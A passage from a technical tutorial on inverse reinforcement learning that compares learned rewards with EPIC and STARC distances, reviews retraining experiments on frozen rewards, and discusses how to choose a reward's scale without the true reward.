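3. Report √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1.

STARC is a family of similar distances that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define for a particular environment:

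1. Remove shaping and S'-redistribution. One way is to choose a fixed policy, calculate its value function V under each reward, and replace that reward with E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')], where S' follows the environment's transition probabilities.
2. Divide each new reward by its norm, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

An example environment has two states, X and Y. The agent can choose its next state freely, and γ = 0.9. The original reward gives 4 for arriving in Y. The second reward is the original multiplied by 10, plus shaping with Φ = 0 at X and 20 at Y. The third gives 4 for changing state. The calculations below weight every transition equally and, for STARC, use a policy that chooses the next state at random.

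| | Original | Scaled and shaped | Pays for changing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X to Y | 4 | 58 | 4 |
| Y to X | 0 | −20 | 4 |
| Y to Y | 4 | 38 | 0 |
| After step 1, in the same order | −2, 2, −2, 2 | −20, 20, −20, 20 | −2, 2, 2, −2 |
| Euclidean distance from the original | 0 | 66.9 | 5.7 |
| EPIC distance from the original | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| STARC distance from the original | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

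For example, the scaled and shaped reward averages 29 from X, 9 from Y and 19 overall, so EPIC's first step turns the 58 into 58 + 0.9 × 9 − 29 − 0.9 × 19 = 20. STARC's first step gives the same numbers here. STARC's distance is twice as large because EPIC, written in the same form, halves the distance between the normalised rewards.

The Euclidean distance wrongly suggests that the second reward is much further from the original than the third. EPIC and STARC correct this, but because they remove the scale, they also give a distance of zero to a reward that is ten times too large for its temperature. The only wrong multipliers they detect are zero and negative numbers. For instance, reversing the sign of the original reward gives an EPIC distance of 1.

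The norms are therefore worth recording before the rewards are divided by them. In the example, the norms are 4 for the original reward and 40 for the second, so their ratio recovers the factor of 10. If two rewards come with different temperatures, their norms are comparable only after each is divided by its temperature. The ratio can be used to put two rewards on the same scale, but not to decide which scale is right.

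Chen and colleagues report a plain correlation between raw rewards for their loop-free method, but shaping can distort this measure. The first two rewards in the table have a correlation of 0.95 rather than 1, even though they rank policies identically.

EPIC's guarantee limits how much true return an agent loses by following the optimal policy for the learned reward. STARC's guarantee limits the loss of true return from any change of policy that doesn't lower the learned return. Neither guarantee applies if the scale c is so small that training makes the policy more random and lowers its learned return.

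EPIC doesn't depend on the environment's transition probabilities, so it can compare rewards that people plan to use in other environments. But it evaluates them on transitions that may never occur, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that learned rewards are inaccurate outside their training data. STARC uses the actual transition probabilities, so its result may not hold in a different environment.

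### What happens when people retrain from scratch

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether learned rewards could train new agents. They learned rewards from simulated preference comparisons while training a first agent, then froze the rewards and trained new agents on them. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they learned ten rewards for each setting and trained five new agents on each reward. This design is better than using many seeds with a single reward because it varies both the reward learning and the training of new agents.

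The number of comparisons was always 2,000, but the first agent's total training ranged up to 8 million steps. Training the first agent for longer improved it but made the new agents worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained first agent supplies mostly good behaviour for comparison, so the reward model learns little about the poor behaviour a new agent starts with.

The retraining experiments largely controlled for scale. The first agent received rewards with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The new agents received the frozen reward network's raw output, which a standard software layer divided by a running standard deviation of discounted returns, so they may have seen smaller rewards than the first agent. But the procedure was the same however long the first agent had trained, so scale is unlikely to explain why training the first agent for longer made retraining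 worse.

A second experiment ruled out the optimiser as an explanation. The grid had an inside and an outside room, with a higher true reward inside. The first agents rarely went outside, and the learned rewards sometimes had false peaks there. The researchers calculated the soft-optimal policy for each frozen reward at α = 0.1. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse. With an average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first agent. A smaller c would have weakened the false peaks and the true reward equally.

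A learned reward can also become less accurate without harming retraining. In a smaller grid, the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward started to grow after 400,000 training steps, but new agents trained on it continued to perform well.

Diwan and colleagues compared rewards learned from demonstrations by their own method, TRIRL, with those learned by AIRL. They froze each reward and used PPO to train new agents on it with new seeds. A score of 1 means expert-level performance.

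| Task | TRIRL, original agent | TRIRL, new agent | AIRL, original agent | AIRL, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

Both methods' scores fell in every task, but AIRL's fell much further, and only some of its seeds learned anything useful. Diwan and colleagues think this is probably because AIRL's reward is reliable only near the policy trained alongside it and the new agents started from different initial weights. They don't report controlling the scale, so a poor match between reward and temperature could also have contributed. AIRL's reward implies a temperature of 1, but the best entropy coefficients in their experiments were between 0.00008 and 0.005. If retraining used coefficients in that range, the reward-to-temperature ratio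 was at least 200 times the one AIRL implies. Running the two sweeps on the saved rewards would show whether this mismatch contributed to the drop.

TRIRL was trained with entropy coefficients ranging from 0.1 to 0.00001. Scores on Ant stayed between 0.94 and 1.01, and scores on the other two tasks were similarly stable. This is encouraging, but the reward was still being learned and could adapt to each coefficient, which a frozen reward can't do.

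*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used an entropy weight of 0.1 while learning the reward and 0.001 while training a policy on it, so that the policy would converge faster. Lowering the weight this much has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the reward by 100. The paper's retraining results therefore describe the reward at 100 times the effective scale at which it was learned.

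Chen and colleagues also trained new agents on the rewards from their loop-free method, using soft actor-critic, but report neither its temperature nor any rescaling of the rewards. Their method requires the expert's action to have a value higher than nearby actions by a set margin. In the smallest maze, new agents succeeded 98% of the time with a margin of 1, but only 57% with a margin of 0.5 and 61% with a margin of 2. Although the margin is in units of reward, these differences can't be attributed to scale alone. Another part of the loss, which matches the expert's action probabilities at an assumed temperature, stayed the same, so changing the margin changes the relative values of actions as well as their size. Multiplying the finished reward by 0.5 and 2 would test scale separately.

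Some results described as reward recovery don't involve retraining. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) has a main table under the heading of reward recovery that gives the returns of policies trained alongside the reward. In a separate test, the researchers reused a learned reward in a lunar landing task after adding wind, and the resulting policy generally landed well, with some failures. They changed the environment in that test but did not examine the reward's scale.

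*EvIL* (2024) also deals with rewards that are learned from demonstrations but fail when a new agent optimises them. Such a failure alone does not show that the scale is wrong, because a reward with the wrong shape fails in much the same way.

### Choosing a scale without the true reward

On a benchmark, researchers can pick the best c by measuring the true return. People who use IRL because they don't know the true reward need another criterion. *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem. *RACE* (2026) addresses the related problem of choosing between saved robot policies without running them.

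The learned return is a poor criterion for choosing c because it favours large values until the optimiser breaks down, even when the agent is exploiting errors in the reward.

*Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) suggests a better starting point, which is to choose between trained agents by dividing each agent's learned reward by the expert's. This is meant to cancel discriminator errors that affect both rewards in proportion, and it also cancels any constant multiplier on the reward.

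To apply this to the driver, suppose the learned reward is 0.5 for A and 0 for B, as under the unit-norm convention. A driver who takes A 90% of the time earns an average of 0.45. Agents trained at α = 1 give these results:

| c | Agent takes A | Agent's average reward, original units | Agent's average divided by the driver's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 4.4 | 90% | 0.45 | 1.00 |
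| 10 | 99% | 0.50 | 1.10 |

Choosing the scale with the highest learned reward would give c = 10. Choosing the scale with a ratio of 1 gives c = 4.4, which reproduces the driver's behaviour. This value also makes the driver's choices most likely, because the feature-matching condition in maximum-entropy IRL applies to c as well. Matching returns is convenient in long tasks because it requires only total rewards, not the probability of every action.

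As with likelihood-based fitting, the expert's average should come from demonstrations held out from fitting the reward. The ratio depends on the reward's offset. If we add 1 to both rewards, the ratio at c = 1 rises from 0.69 to 0.90, though it still equals 1 at c = 4.4. If averages can be negative or close to zero, it is safer to check whether the difference between the agent's and the expert's averages is zero.

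When the aim is to outperform the expert rather than match it, people can compare pairs of runs from different values of c, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one. A second reward, learned by another method, is another check. If a larger c raises the return under the training reward but lowers it under the second reward, the agent is probably exploiting an error that the two rewards don't share. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping learned rewards by their EPIC distance, since a reward that several methods agree on is more likely to be right.

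A sweep in powers of ten is only a first pass. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) found that most values of the coefficient scaling its learned reward worked, but raising it from the usual 1.25 to 2 greatly reduced performance on antmaze, a navigation benchmark. After the coarse sweep finds a good region, a second sweep in factors of two or less can show how wide that region is. A value near the middle leaves the most room for error.
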